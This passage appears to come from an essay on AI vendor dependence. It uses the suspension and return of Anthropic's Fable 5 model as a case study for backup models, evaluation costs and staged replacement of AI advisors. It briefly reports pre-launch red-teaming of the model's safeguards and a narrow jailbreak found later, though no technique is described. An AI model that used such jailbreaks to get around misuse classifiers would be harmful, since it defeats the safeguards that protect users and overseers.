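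The effect on users seems to have been modest. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* notes that Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Forrester's *Total Recall* adds that substantial disruption was unlikely because most businesses hadn't yet built the models into anything important. These are analysts' judgments rather than measurements. About 100 security professionals complained in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", but the effect of losing a capability for 19 days is hard to quantify. The damage would probably have been much greater if the order had come after a year of use, and Forrester warns that the next suspension may not come so early in a model's life.

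HTTP Public Key Pinning locked out Smashing Magazine's readers because their own browsers refused the new key. Anthropic's customers hadn't refused anything, and no evaluation of theirs could have prevented the withdrawal. Afterwards, a program that accepted only Fable 5 stopped working, while one that accepted a substitute might have continued with a model that nobody had evaluated for the job. Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to its other models, and to pause any work that couldn't tolerate lower quality, different safety behaviour or different use of tools. Wendlandt and colleagues described the same trade-off between security and availability for keys.

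The episode also suggests that a long initial evaluation doesn't settle how much a later finding should matter. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, a British government institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely to exist, and maintained that the one discovered later exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the discovery, but the security professionals also saw no real risk in it. The US government had taken part in the testing and still withdrew the model within days.

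Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a program that screens requests for attempts at misuse, and that blocked requests go to another model, Opus 4.8. An overseer who had finished an evaluation on 11 June therefore had a reason to repeat at least part of it on 1 July, although the model's name was the same. Access also changed. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports that many subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and would then have to pay with usage credits. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, told businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

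### A backup that somebody has tested

For an AI advisor, the equivalent of HPKP's backup key is a second advisor that the overseer has already evaluated. Forrester recommends testing fallback models before anyone needs them, building software that can send requests to more than one provider, and listing every process that depends on a single named model. It warns that this takes engineering and redesign, because models behave differently.

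Keeping backups also takes more evaluations. In the invented example, giving each of the 12 advisors its own backup would double the yearly total to 5,760 hours. If one backup could stand in for four advisors, and one evaluation covered all four jobs, the total would be 3,600 hours.

A backup is useful only if it is unlikely to disappear at the same time as the main advisor. If each is unavailable for 19 days a year and the outages are independent, the overseer will be without both for about one day a year. If a single government order covers both, she will be without both for all 19 days. Somebody who had chosen Mythos 5 as the backup for Fable 5 would have lost both on the same evening. An older Anthropic model would have remained available in June, but not under an order that covered the whole company.

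A foreign provider isn't an easy answer either. Forrester points out that it has its own government and export controls, and suggests looking into models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Nobody can switch those off remotely, and the overseer can check their weights with a hash. But she needs the hardware, and the best downloadable models are usually somewhat weaker than the best commercial ones.

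For some work the right backup is a person. Gartner makes this point about processes that depended on a top model and couldn't run on a weaker one. The water company could go back to having staff rank pipes by age and past leaks. But it would need to keep people who know how to do this, and they may lose the skill if the advisor does the work for several years.

### Replacing an advisor in stages

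When a change is planned, the overseer can keep the old advisor running while she tries out the new one. OpenSSH similarly uses a server's old host key to introduce a new one while both still work. In OpenSSH, though, the old key authenticates the server, which then signs with the new key to prove that it holds that one too. If the old advisor approves of the new one, the overseer has only another AI system's opinion.

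She can learn more by giving both advisors the same questions and checking where their answers differ. Suppose they disagree on 5% of the 2,000 questions the company asks in a month. At ten minutes each, she can review those 100 disagreements in about 17 hours, less than half the time of a full evaluation. The comparison won't reveal errors that both advisors make. The company also has to pay for two advisors during the comparison, and the provider has to keep the old one available, which Anthropic couldn't do on 12 June.

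The new advisor can then take over the least important decisions first. Redwood Research expects people to hand work to AI systems gradually in much the same way, starting with projects where a mistake wouldn't be disastrous, so that the work serves as a test. It warns that this becomes a very inefficient way to learn if problems take a long time to appear. A pipe that the new advisor wrongly calls sound may not burst for ten years, and at six updates a year, the provider will have changed the advisor about 60 times by then.
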